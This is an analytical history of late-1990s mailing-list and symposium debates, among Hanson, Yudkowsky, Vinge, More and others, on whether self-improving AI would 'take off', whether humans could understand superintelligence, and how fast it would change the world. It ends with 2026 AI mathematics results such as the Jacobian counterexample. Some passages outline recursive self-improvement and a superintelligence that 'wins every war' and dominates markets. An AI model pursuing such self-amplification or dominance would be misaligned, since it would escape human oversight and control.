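The engineer example can be worked out by assuming that the first improvement takes one unit of time and that an engineer who is 1% smarter does the same work 1.01 times as fast.

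If every improvement is equally hard, the second takes 1/1.01 units, the third takes 1/1.01², and so on. These times add up to 1/(1 − 1/1.01), which is 101 units. The engineer makes infinitely many improvements in that time, and its intelligence grows without limit.

If each improvement takes 1% more work than the one before, the extra difficulty cancels the extra intelligence. Every improvement then takes one unit of time, and intelligence grows exponentially, at 1% per unit. If each takes 2% more work, each improvement takes about 1% longer than the last, and intelligence rises roughly in a straight line. Doubling the engineer's intelligence takes about 70 improvements, so small differences in difficulty add up to very large differences in time.

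| Extra work at each step | Units of time for the first doubling | Units of time for the second doubling | Long-run pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 25 | Unlimited after 101 units |
| 0.5% | 59 | 42 | Unlimited after 202 units |
| 1% | 70 | 70 | Exponential |
| 2% | 100 | 198 | Roughly linear |
| 3% | 147 | 578 | Slower and slower |
| 10% | About 4,300 | About 1.6 million | Nearly at a standstill |

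Even in the last case, the engineer can pass any level given enough time, because harder steps delay the next gain but each gain is still 1%. An absolute ceiling requires the gains themselves to shrink fast enough for their total to converge. For example, if the first gain is 1% and each later one is 1% smaller than the one before (0.99%, then about 0.98%), the engineer can never exceed about 2.7 times its starting intelligence. If each gain is 10% smaller than the last, it stops about 10% above where it began. Gains of 1%, a half of 1%, a third of 1% and so on shrink too slowly to create a ceiling and add up without limit, although it would take roughly 10^30 of them to double the engineer's intelligence.

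The last row of the table and the sequence of fractions both describe a ceiling in practice, a level nobody would pay to exceed. Hanson's argument can therefore support a ceiling only if difficulty rises steeply. His evidence pointed to a milder rise. Computers had improved at a constant exponential rate while the number and ability of the people working on them rose, as in the 1% row.

Yudkowsky had earlier published a version of the equal-difficulty case. He wrote that computer speeds double every two years. Once computers as intelligent as people do the research, their first doubling still takes two years, but the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so computing power becomes infinite four years after they start. Hanson raised this passage on the list on 18 September 1998, calling it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. He objected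 that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast computers improved, and that few people would expect twice as many researchers to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, and agreed that he had no grounds for assuming that the doubling time would stay the same forever.

Damien Sullivan, who had also commented in the symposium, noticed that the illustration described an existing process, in which engineers use each chip to design the next, faster one. He expected this loop to keep producing exponential growth and saw no reason why it should become explosive.

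### Efficiency and the stall

Yudkowsky made his technical argument in reply to More, whose doubt he called the best objection anyone had raised. On 7 September 1998, he posted extracts from the longer *Singularity Analysis* in *Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)*.

He described a seed AI with three quantities. Power is the amount of computing it has, efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power, and intelligence is the result of the two. A more intelligent AI can write better code for itself, which raises its efficiency and makes it more intelligent still. Power stays roughly fixed in the short term, since the AI has to wait months for better computers unless it is intelligent enough to design them.

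The outcome then depends on how much efficiency each gain in intelligence produces. Suppose that one extra unit of intelligence lets the AI improve its code by enough to gain another half a unit. That half leads to a quarter, the quarter to an eighth, and so on, until the AI levels off two units above where it started. If each unit yields 0.9 of another, it levels off ten units above. If each unit yields at least one more, the AI keeps improving for as long as that ratio holds. Yudkowsky called the level where this begins the "Transcend Point". Below it, the curve of efficiency against intelligence flattens out and the AI stalls at what he called a bottleneck.

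An AI might get past a bottleneck by running each search ten times as long, as if it had ten times the computing power, or by waiting for faster hardware. But neither is certain to work if the problem is in the AI's basic design.

He expected the main bottleneck to come below the human level, before the AI understood its own architecture. An AI with human abilities would have others that people lack. He imagined a "codic cortex", which would perceive program code as directly as the visual cortex perceives shapes. He also imagined combining the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. The combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, search a million moves, and have the answer in a fraction of a second. An AI that could program this way would be better than its builders at improving it.

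The outcome could depend on how much computing power the first seed AI needed to reach human level. If it were so badly written that it needed a hundred times the power of a brain, it would have a great deal to spare once it learned to use that power well, and its intelligence would rise rapidly. If its programmers had been very efficient, it might reach human level on a tenth of a brain's power and have nothing left to gain by improving its code. It could then stay at human level through several doublings of hardware power. Yudkowsky thought it could stay there for ten years at most.

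This model allows for More's doubt, which the shape of the efficiency curve would settle. But Yudkowsky had no measurements of that curve. He told Hanson on 8 September that a seed AI would alternate between sharp snaps and bottlenecks, because each gain either sustains the reaction or does not. That conclusion is too strong. If each unit of intelligence yields 1.01 further units and each round of improvement takes a month, the reaction sustains itself, but slowly. The ratio can also fall gradually towards one as the AI uses up the easy improvements, which is Hanson's objection in Yudkowsky's terms.

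In a list of reasons why ordinary human life might continue alongside superintelligence, Yudkowsky rated bottlenecks "slightly plausible" and a basic upper limit "not plausible". He argued briefly against the limit, saying that people like him had already sketched dozens of things to do with a lot of computing power. This explains why someone might want more intelligence, but it gives little reason to believe that anyone could build it.

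### A few big wins or many small ones

In his reply on 8 September, Hanson drew on the history of human improvement. He argued that smarter creatures make any given improvement more easily, but that this advantage is offset because they have already made the easy ones. He added that growth comes from the whole world economy rather than from one creature working on itself, and that most of it consists of small improvements. He asked why a seed AI working alone should find a long run of large, easy improvements.

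Yudkowsky thought AI research had advanced by a few big wins "in a vast wasteland of useless failures", including EURISKO and neural networks. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, proposed a test of this. If half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since that was plainly untrue, he argued, the field must also depend on many small insights that take years to pick up. Douglas Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, had drawn the same lesson from his program. He concluded that researchers had found most of the big wins, and went on to build CYC, a huge collection of small pieces of everyday knowledge.

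Hanson's test shows that small insights mattered to a human programmer in 1998. John Clark objected on the list that a machine that needed a million of them might collect them quickly, and asked what would happen if the rate of discovery rose "astronomically". Hanson replied that he would first need to hear why it would.

Yudkowsky also drew on prehistory, describing the arrival of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, as a sudden breakthrough after a long period of stability. Hanson replied that any such breakthrough had raised the rate of growth without raising the level overnight, since the number of Cro-Magnons did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. He wrote that evolution had sharply increased intelligence, and that the growth that followed was in culture and perhaps in population.

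Yudkowsky's example suggests that a modest biological change can have enormous consequences. But evolution made the change, so it does not show a mind improving itself. He had told Hanson that nobody could draw conclusions about a seed AI from human evolution, and that objection should apply to his own example too.

### Did Hanson's examples hold intelligence constant?

In December 1998 Yudkowsky gave his most direct answer to Hanson's list of examples, saying that all of them involved "roughly constant intelligence" and "a total lack of positive feedback". The Flynn effect improves brains but not evolution, which designed them. Moore's law improves chips and chip design tools but not the designers' brains. A fixed ability applied to the same problem will run out of easy gains. If intelligence itself rises, each increase produces what he called "a new prioritized list", because a smarter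 mind can see improvements it could not see before.

Yudkowsky admitted that IQ, knowledge, communication and design tools had all improved, but he counted none of these improvements as feedback. Hanson called this a theory of a "magic something else", in which intelligence, whatever Yudkowsky meant by it, had apparently not changed for eons and would become enormously powerful once someone learned to improve it. Hanson wrote that this might be true, but that such a thing might not exist.

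Yudkowsky was wrong to claim that the examples contain no feedback, because chip designers use the previous generation of chips, as Finney and Sullivan had both pointed out. Hanson later applied the same reasoning to IQ, arguing that if scores are rising because of what humans do, humans must be in a feedback loop with themselves.

A weaker version of the claim is reasonable. In each example, part of the system that makes the improvements stays the same. Mike Lorrey suggested on the list that better schooling and nutrition had helped people reach their brains' existing potential without raising it. On this view, the twentieth century is evidence about a loop with one slow component, the human brain, and a machine that could rewrite all of itself would not have that component.

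Finney had also partly answered Hanson's 1996 question about when the effect would begin, in September 1998. He suggested that computers had so far contributed too little for anyone to notice, because nearly all the world's thinking still happened in brains. If computer power kept growing, it would exceed all human brainpower within a few decades, and the combined total would then grow at the much faster rate of computers. Hanson accepted this as a plausible way to think about growth, but he calculated that even then the total would double about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

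So Yudkowsky had a good reason not to treat Hanson's examples as a forecast. But he also assumed that new improvements would keep coming fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty. A smarter engineer may well see new improvements, but each might take 2% more work than the old ones, or 10% more. Hanson was asking how large that increase would be, and Yudkowsky assumed a favourable answer. He came close to saying so in a February 1999 message that Brown quoted. He wrote that in human experience, most major bottlenecks give way to a very slight increase in intelligence, and he assumed that this would hold all the way up "for lack of a better-supported alternative".

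Hanson's position also had a gap. His examples show that difficulty has risen about as fast as human ability in observed cases, but not that it would continue to do so if the designers became more intelligent. Neither man had a measurement that could settle the question, and serious attempts at one came only after 2015.

### Murphy's Counterpoint

Vinge came closest to stating diminishing returns as a formula. In his response to More, he imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the Singularity had never happened. The reason was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. In this scenario, every attempt to build a very large system would fail, and the first famous example would be the millennium bug, a date-handling fault that programmers were then racing to fix before 2000.

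Under Vinge's law, software improves with the logarithm of hardware. If each doubling of the hardware improves software by one step, a thousandfold increase gives about ten steps and a millionfold increase about twenty. By the heat calculation above, a machine using the brain's 20 watts could do between 70 and 70 million times as much computing as a brain, which would give between 6 and 26 steps. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had given no way to measure how large an improvement each step is, so it is unclear whether 26 steps is a little or a lot.

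The law creates a ceiling only if hardware stops improving. If hardware keeps doubling at regular intervals, software keeps improving by equal steps. If better software also speeds up hardware design in proportion to its own effectiveness, the doublings come more and more often, and the effectiveness of software grows exponentially despite the logarithm.

Vinge was more interested in signs of whether the world was heading that way. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers kept treating large systems as engineering, with every step specified in advance, but he would expect the Singularity if they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology. He thought people would accept some animal unpredictability even in systems on which lives depended, as they always had with dogs. On 15 September he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, followed by no Singularity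 because nobody learns to manage the complexity of software.

### Billy Brown's formula and his series

Billy Brown started another thread that December by claiming that the more advanced a technology becomes, the more work it takes to improve. Leitl (1998) disagreed in *Challenge of Design Complexity*. He argued that living organisms are far more complex and robust than anything people have made, even though no engineer designed them. He said people could copy evolution's method of trial and selection, using cheap computing power instead of insight.

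Brown did not think his claim ruled out acceleration. An AI that has made itself 1% smarter knows nothing about how hard the next 1% will be, he wrote. It could be 10% harder, 0.5% harder, or no harder at all, and the only way to find out is to try. He was more confident about narrow abilities. An AI that keeps improving just one of them will run into diminishing returns, because its other abilities cannot handle the complexity of the new design. A society that works on many technologies at once can avoid this, and he believed that recent progress had outpaced the rising difficulty. He proposed this formula:

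Progress per unit of time = (R × P × I) / (T × C)

R is the resources each researcher has, P is the number of researchers, and I is their average intelligence. T is the current level of technology, which makes the next advance harder, and C is the effort researchers need to communicate. Brown argued that technology already raises R and lowers C. If it could also raise I, progress would accelerate at an increasing rate.

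Hanson replied that the point about the next 1% was his own. He also objected that Brown assumed progress comes mainly from researchers. He asked which trend showed the acceleration and suggested putting the claims into a specific mathematical model. Brown answered that he meant technological progress, which economic statistics do not always capture.

Hanson's suggestion was a good one, because the formula can give almost any result depending on how fast difficulty rises. If the number of researchers stays fixed while resources and ease of communication both rise in proportion to T, the rate of progress is proportional to T × T / T, or T, and technology grows exponentially. If intelligence also rises in proportion to T, the rate is proportional to T², and technology becomes infinite in a finite time. Brown said only that progress would speed up more and more, but he had put T in the denominator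 without explaining why difficulty should rise in direct proportion to technology. Even with intelligence rising, growth is only exponential if difficulty rises with the square of T, and progress is merely steady if difficulty rises with the cube.

Mitchell Porter had similarly suggested in the symposium that people could model the growth of intelligence by making assumptions about how its difficulty depends on the resources of the mind trying to grow, though he added, "Garbage In, Garbage Out". In 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* still described smarter agents producing even smarter ones as a prospect that nobody had formally modelled.

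Early in 1999, Brown set out his views at greater length in *Intelligence, IE, and SI* (Brown 1999). He first defined intelligence as the area under a curve on a graph that places many abilities side by side and shows the level of each by its height. On this definition, a superintelligence is a mind with an astronomically large area, even if it is hopeless at some things. He also assumed, for the sake of argument, that only physics limits how complex a mind can be, which ruled out an absolute ceiling from the start.

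In the third part of the series, Brown compared ways of making a software mind more intelligent. Faster hardware would help with little extra work, and he expected each doubling of processing power to add at least the same amount of ability. Murphy's Counterpoint describes the same logarithmic relationship, but Vinge offered it as the best case, not the minimum. The mind could also think for longer, or devote most of its processing power to the problem it was working on, which Brown thought might amount to a speed increase of 10 to 100 times.

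Better algorithms might yield improvements of several orders of magnitude, but Brown thought this route was self-limiting because, once a programmer has applied all the known methods, further gains need new discoveries, which are slow and erratic. When Yudkowsky objected that this applied only if intelligence stayed constant, Brown agreed. He said that work on any one approach becomes exponentially harder until it seems impossible to continue, and then somebody restates the problem in different terms and the easy gains begin again.

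Brown thought Hanson's low-hanging fruit argument ignored that breakthroughs come from insight, not extra effort. That is a fair description of how fields advance, but it moves the difficulty from finding improvements to finding new approaches, which might also become harder to find. Brown said only that a self-improving mind "might or might not" make fast, open-ended progress, depending on the abilities it started with.

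### The thread of October 2000

The argument came back in October 2000, when J. R. Molloy wrote that a smarter brain must be better at seeing how to improve itself. In *Intelligence increase*, Dan Fabulich (2000) granted this but said progress could still slow down, because each equal step in intelligence might require exponentially more computations. If each step took twice as many as the last, and a mind's speed rose in proportion to its level, going from level 20 to 21 would take about 500 times as long as going from level 10 to 11, even though the mind would be working twice as fast. Fabulich added that the reverse was just as possible, with small amounts of extra work producing huge increases in intelligence, and wrote, "Frankly, we're basically in the dark here." Molloy accepted the point and guessed that somebody on the list had made it before.

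Hanson disagreed that they had no evidence, citing the Flynn effect. He took IQ to be rising by about 3% a year, if the rise was exponential, and compared this with two rough measures of how much thinking humanity does: population, growing at about 1.5% a year, and world output, growing at about 4%. From these he estimated how strongly IQ depends on total thinking. If computers came to do most of the world's thinking, and their total power doubled every two years, he calculated that IQ would double every 1.4 years on one measure and every 4 years on the other. This growth would be dramatic but would not produce super-minds overnight.

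The calculation overstates the Flynn effect tenfold, which makes his case look weaker than it is. The usual estimate is about three IQ points a decade, or 0.3% a year, not 3%. With that figure, Hanson's method gives a doubling time of about 10 years based on population and about 27 years based on world output. A more serious problem is that IQ scores rank people against each other. Nobody knows what it would mean for an IQ to double, so the trend is poor evidence about minds far outside the human range.

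Hanson also concluded from his method that if intelligence grows with the total amount of thinking in the world, no single laboratory will suddenly break through to superintelligence, because each does only a tiny share of that thinking. This follows only if improvements spread, since a laboratory that kept its discoveries to itself while using everyone else's could pull ahead.

Leitl now agreed that humanity was in a feedback loop with itself, but he expected the loop to run out without a change of "substrate", the physical material that thinking runs on. He said, for example, that he would never be able to factor enormous numbers in his head, however hard he studied. He thought people would eventually move to a new substrate, but that keeping growth smooth through the change would take very clever timing.

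Hanson replied that technology has often grown smoothly through such changes. Each design, of a train engine or particle accelerator for example, improves quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. By then another design has usually begun to improve, and the overall trend tends to be exponential. He thought economic forces produced this pattern naturally, without clever timing.

Leitl was "halfway convinced". The pattern that persuaded him counts against both a ceiling and a sudden leap, because each design has a limit but the series of designs need not have one. The series continues only if people keep finding new designs. Hanson, who had spent four years arguing that improvements get harder, expected people to keep finding them.

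## Whether human minds can already understand anything, 1998

Better designs might produce minds that people could never understand, or only minds that think as people do, but faster and with more memory. Yudkowsky had written that the "Powers", a name for superintelligent beings from Vinge's fiction, are beyond human comprehension. Sullivan (1996), in *PHIL*, replied that he had seen no reason to consider this more than religious faith. He reused the message as his comment for Hanson's symposium, where it became the standard statement of the universality argument.

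### Sullivan's argument

The argument depends on a result about computers. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time, following a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of it. Set out in steps, Sullivan's reasoning is roughly this:

1. A person with pencil and paper can follow any table of rules, so many people can act as universal computers.
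2. A superintelligent machine is still a computer, and a universal computer with enough time and memory can carry out any computation that another computer can.
3. A person with enough time and paper could therefore reproduce every step of the machine's thinking.
4. Anyone who can reproduce every step of a thought can understand it.
5. So people could understand anything that a superintelligence understands.

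Sullivan compared the gap between people and Powers to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. A difference in kind would be more like the gap between a wristwatch and any computer, and he saw no reason to believe that such a difference exists above the human level. Every theorem that people have proved might be obvious to a newborn Power, but it would still be exploring the same territory. He concluded, in what he called a "very vague thesis", that any thinking being, including any human without brain damage, can comprehend whatever another can.

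Leitl thought it presumptuous to suppose that nothing could be as far above an ape in intelligence as the ape is above other animals. He wrote that if he could understand a superintelligence, either it would not be one or he would be its equal. Sullivan answered in July 1998 that his own assumption was no more presumptuous than assuming that no future programming language will compute things that existing ones cannot. People who expect human-level AI already assume that thinking is computation, he argued, and "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." It therefore seemed "slightly incoherent" to him to add that the AI could become something people are intrinsically unable to understand.

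He expected that whatever happened would very likely be explainable, even if people could not predict it, just as nobody in 1798 could have predicted 1898.

### Goldfish and insects

Vinge had said that people would understand superhuman minds about as well as goldfish understand people. In his symposium comment, Hanson objected that this treats understanding as a ladder on which each creature is baffled by anything much higher up. He thought the important division was between creatures that can think abstractly and those that cannot. Goldfish don't understand people because they seem unable to understand anything abstract. Humans have general language, which can express an enormous range of claims, so someone could explain to them how an unfamiliar mind works. If the explanation were too complex for one person, a group could divide it up, as groups already do with systems that no individual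 fully understands.

Hanson's version requires only that explanations exist and that people can follow them, not that anyone imitate a superintelligence with pencil and paper. But he also wrote that some "really stupid" computer programs can understand almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. A program can store an explanation and draw a few conclusions from it without grasping much, so this example makes understanding look easier than it is.

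Finney considered the analogy from the insects' point of view in a message he posted in July 1998 and again in September. He argued that insects probably understand nothing, so it means little to say that they do not understand people. He thought it fairer to ask whether an insect's model of the world works when the insect meets a human, and he answered that it often does. A butterfly treats people as large animals to avoid, which is sensible because some people carry nets. Lice, ants and cockroaches have done well around people without any idea of what people are thinking. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about superintelligences without coming close to appreciating their thoughts.

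But his examples come from insects that survived. A butterfly's instinct to avoid large animals gives it no warning that a farmer is about to spray the field. The events that a simple model misses may matter more to the insect than those the model predicts.

Bostrom thought people could predict quite a lot about the world after the Singularity. In his own symposium comment, he called unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that knowledge of that world is impossible, not just that people lack it. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that someone who knew its values could roughly predict what it would turn the world into, even if people could understand the details no better than goldfish understand human life.

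### Vinge's concession

In his response to Hanson, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against the idea that any creature with human-level thinking could understand higher levels in a general way, "though perhaps slowly". His intuition was still that higher levels would be unknowable, but it relied partly on analogies between superhuman minds and networks of computers. He settled for the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable".

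He even described a superhuman mind that people could imagine fairly easily. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part may be small. A superhuman mind might have a self-aware part no deeper than a person's, but draw on a vastly larger unconscious to make decisions. From the outside, it would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

Hanson wrote on 7 September that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and turned to the question of timing. But on 19 September Vinge still wrote that the coming change would very likely be comparable to the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, or a goldfish and a human. The next day Mitchell Porter announced that he had settled the matter by flipping a coin and concluded that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible.

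### Copying a thought and understanding it

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky called step 4 of Sullivan's argument "flat wrong" as mathematics. He imagined a process whose output no machine with fewer than a quintillion (10^18) internal states could produce. A person with unlimited time and paper could work through it step by step, but a brain with 10^14 synapses could never represent what the whole process was doing.

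The example proves less than he thought. Sullivan had already granted that some ideas might need more memory than people have. And if nothing simpler can produce the output, a superintelligence might be able to hold the whole process in mind, but it could not simplify it much either.

Yudkowsky doubted that processes of that size would matter, and his other examples are better. A dog could learn to push a Turing machine's tokens around without understanding the computation. Yudkowsky could simulate all of another person's neurons by hand and probably never glimpse one of that person's thoughts. Even a short program might be impossible to understand if its parts interact in too many ways for a brain to picture the whole.

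The arithmetic supports him. On Bostrom's higher estimate, a brain performs 10^17 operations a second, so someone who carried out one operation a second on paper would need about 3 billion years to reproduce one second of an ordinary person's thinking. People understand one another anyway, so they must be doing something other than emulation.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing and also commented in the symposium, had objected to step 3 in July 1998. He wrote that universal computers can all compute the same things but may need very different amounts of time and material. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of the states 0 and 1. To describe 300 qubits in full, an ordinary computer may have to keep track of 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If brains are ordinary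 computers, as Nielsen assumed, no brain could follow such a machine in detail, even with as much paper as the universe could supply.

Hanson asked whether this was the sense of "incomprehensible" that mattered, since physicists already understood a good deal about quantum computers without having built any large ones. Nielsen agreed that it wasn't. Peter Shor had invented a quantum method for factoring large numbers and proved that it works, even though no person could follow its operations one by one. Physicists also use thermodynamics to predict how a gas will behave without tracking its molecules. Nielsen hoped for a similar theory of superintelligences, though he still thought his example refuted Sullivan's thesis.

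The theorem about universal computers does not establish what people can understand, because copying a computation is different from understanding it. The dog in Yudkowsky's example copies a computation without understanding it, and Shor understood one that nobody can copy. These objections do not refute Hanson's version, provided that every important thought has an explanation short enough for a person to use.

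Broderick doubted that human minds can already understand anything. In a message quoted in *Intelligence scaling* (Bradbury, 2001), he imagined a superhuman speaker who translates a very complex statement into English, piece by piece. A listener might follow every piece but be unable to hold enough of them in mind at once to see what they meant together. Writing the pieces down helps with storage, but at some point a reader has to bring them together. Bradbury added that people who cannot hold a whole problem in mind will also struggle to solve it, and he gave Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. A mathematician had proved that theorem a few years earlier, after centuries of work by others, so a problem can look too large for a human mind until somebody finds the right way to divide it.

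### Understanding too late

If Sullivan was right that people could eventually understand anything, no thought that a superintelligence had would be permanently beyond them. But this would not limit the advantage that the superintelligence gained by having those thoughts first.

Sullivan wrote that a detailed understanding of a greater mind might be obsolete by the time it arrived. His example was an 8086, a processor from 1978, used to break codes that a far newer chip changes every day. The old chip might eventually break each code, but long after the message had lost its value. In his symposium comment he also allowed for a "practical singularity", in which beings that think a thousand times faster than people "swamp us all". Such a being would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. A person who understood one of its ideas after a year of study would by then be a thousand years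 of thought behind.

Bostrom also conceded, in a list message on weak and strong superintelligence, that people could in principle simulate a superintelligence step by step. But he thought that in practice its processing power might be so superior that it was least misleading to call it qualitatively better. He argued that a gifted child from ancient Rome, raised in the modern world, could learn to do whatever modern people do, but that no amount of education would make a modern person the equal of a superintelligence.

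The universality argument is therefore compatible with a superintelligence that wins every war, dominates every market and makes every scientific discovery first. It supports a ceiling on useful intelligence only if usefulness means having thoughts that nobody else could grasp, and hardly anything people want from intelligence requires such thoughts.

### The Jacobian counterexample

In 1998 nobody could test these claims by trying to understand the ideas of a machine that outperformed experts. By 2026 AI systems were settling mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades, and mathematicians could try to understand the results. If they failed, that would not refute Sullivan, since they might only need more time. He had acknowledged this problem, adding to his thesis that he might never know if he was wrong. But these cases show how quickly people can follow such work.

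The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to take one point with several coordinates to another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squeezes space around each point. If it is never zero, the map can be undone in a small region around any point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the original everywhere.

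On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a map in three dimensions for which this is false. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that by his account Akhil Mathew had prompted the question, and the AI system Claude Fable did work that led to the map. They verified it with proof-checking software that day. The map sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

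- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. Anyone who can multiply fractions can check this.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that the map looks like a "massive miracle" when presented this way. Roughly 1,300 coefficients have to cancel for the determinant to be constant. A polynomial of this degree in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have only 360 to adjust. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map.

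By the next day, Tao could explain geometrically most of what had seemed miraculous. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics are the product of three different linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial. Three different pairs therefore produce the same cubic, so the multiplication cannot be undone everywhere. It can still be undone locally, because a small change to the pair moves the roots only slightly, and someone who knows roughly what the pair was can tell which root belongs to the linear polynomial. This works as long as the two polynomials share no root, which a further condition guarantees.

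The construction so far has too many dimensions, so we have to take a three-dimensional slice of it. One type of slice turns out to be ordinary three-dimensional space in disguise. Tao proved this by calculation but had no completely satisfying geometric explanation. He also disclosed that he had used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations.

The discovery looked miraculous, and then people found a short explanation in terms of ideas mathematicians had long known, much as Hanson would have expected. But Tao's explanation shows only that people can understand the idea. It is not evidence that a person would have found it, just as following the solution to a chess problem is not evidence that the reader could have solved it. Explaining a known map is much easier than choosing the right construction from all the possible ones without knowing whether a counterexample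 exists.

People's long failure to find the counterexample also does not show that they never could have. Many of them may have been trying to prove the conjecture instead, and a patient algebraist has everything needed to construct the counterexample.

### Proofs that people had not yet read

People followed an AI's argument about the unit distance problem and then improved on its result. Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, asking how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an upper limit. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues gave a short version of the argument, which they had checked themselves. They traced its crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to earlier work by human mathematicians. Quanta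 Magazine (2026) reported that people had substantially improved on the result within weeks.

The Unique Games Conjecture was harder to understand. It implies that, on the field's usual assumptions, efficient algorithms for many optimisation problems cannot find even approximate answers slightly better than those the standard methods give. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, among 372 mathematical results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It appeared that humans had so far understood almost none of the 372 proofs.

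Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof of the conjecture for years. She told him that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work could be used despite known impossibility results. She asked OpenAI's Astra model for clear statements of what one component achieved, and it assembled them from claims scattered through the paper. The proof uses a new error-correcting code, a way of encoding information so that errors can be detected, with a recursive construction that she called "alien craziness". She still thought another proof might use a more natural code.

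Her complaint about the writing isn't evidence of a limit on human understanding, since people also write unreadable papers. Her remark about the code is more relevant, but within a day she could say what sort of object it was and how it differed from the codes experts already used, which is the kind of high-level description Nielsen had in mind. The case does count against the idea that a lone person with time and paper can understand anything, because she needed another machine to explain the first one's work.

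It is also unclear how far ahead of people the AI was. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof. Human research on the problem had not stalled, so the AI may have been only years ahead.

These results answer questions that people had asked, in a subject where experts expect every argument to break down into steps that someone can check. The systems that produced them had also learned from human mathematics. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a much greater mind would have thoughts with no short explanation, but they are better evidence about speed. In November 2026 Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reported in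 *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 600 days to read the code. It is long mostly because the checker requires so much detail, though, and the main ideas may be far shorter.

Tao has warned that results could start to arrive faster than people can review and absorb them, according to The Decoder. An expert who needed a month to understand each of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October would need 31 years to get through them all. A hundred such experts could divide the work, as Hanson said groups do, and finish in about four months, but they would fall behind if releases of that size came more often than that.

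## Whether more intelligence would change the world quickly, 1998 and after

In Hanson's 1998 symposium, More questioned whether human-level machines would quickly become much more intelligent. Even if they did, he expected their effects on the world to be gradual, "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a superintelligence whose ideas went beyond human understanding might still have to wait for the rest of the world to act on them.

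### Money, experiments and slower colleagues

According to More, computer scientists found an overnight transformation easier to believe in than economists did. He argued that a superintelligence would need a lot of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Even a very fast thinker would have to run experiments and wait for the results. He cited business computing as a precedent. Companies had used computers for decades, but productivity had visibly improved only in the last few years, as they reorganised their work around the machines.

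He thought the pace would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. One or a few would hardly speed up the economy. If superintelligence came from combining people with machines, which he considered the most likely route, it could spread quickly, but institutions would still slow its effects.

Arithmetic supports his point about experiments. Suppose a new drug takes four years of thinking and six years of trials. Someone who thinks a million times as fast finishes the thinking in about two minutes, but the drug still takes six years. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project, faster thinking alone cannot speed the project up by more than a factor of 1/(1 − f), a limit known to computer engineers as Amdahl's law. For the drug, f is 0.4, so the limit is about 1.7.

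A mind that thinks better as well as faster might avoid part of this limit. If most of those six years go to testing compounds that fail, a researcher who chose the right compound first would skip most of the trials. The arithmetic therefore applies best to minds that are only faster, but More meant his second doubt to cover minds far more intelligent than people.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a similar argument about experiments in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars have improved through the same kind of loop, in which better driving brings better data, but their progress took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are so dangerous. Research on drugs or economic policy needs experiments on people, and societies will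 limit how many of those are run.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very quickly, replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice. It argued that the two decades therefore reflect how much data present systems need, and that future systems may need less. This is a good answer about learning to drive, but a weaker one about proving that a driver is safe. A company would need its cars to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, from road records alone and with 95% confidence, that they have fewer than one per 100 million miles. More intelligent software doesn't reduce the miles needed, although regulators might accept other evidence.

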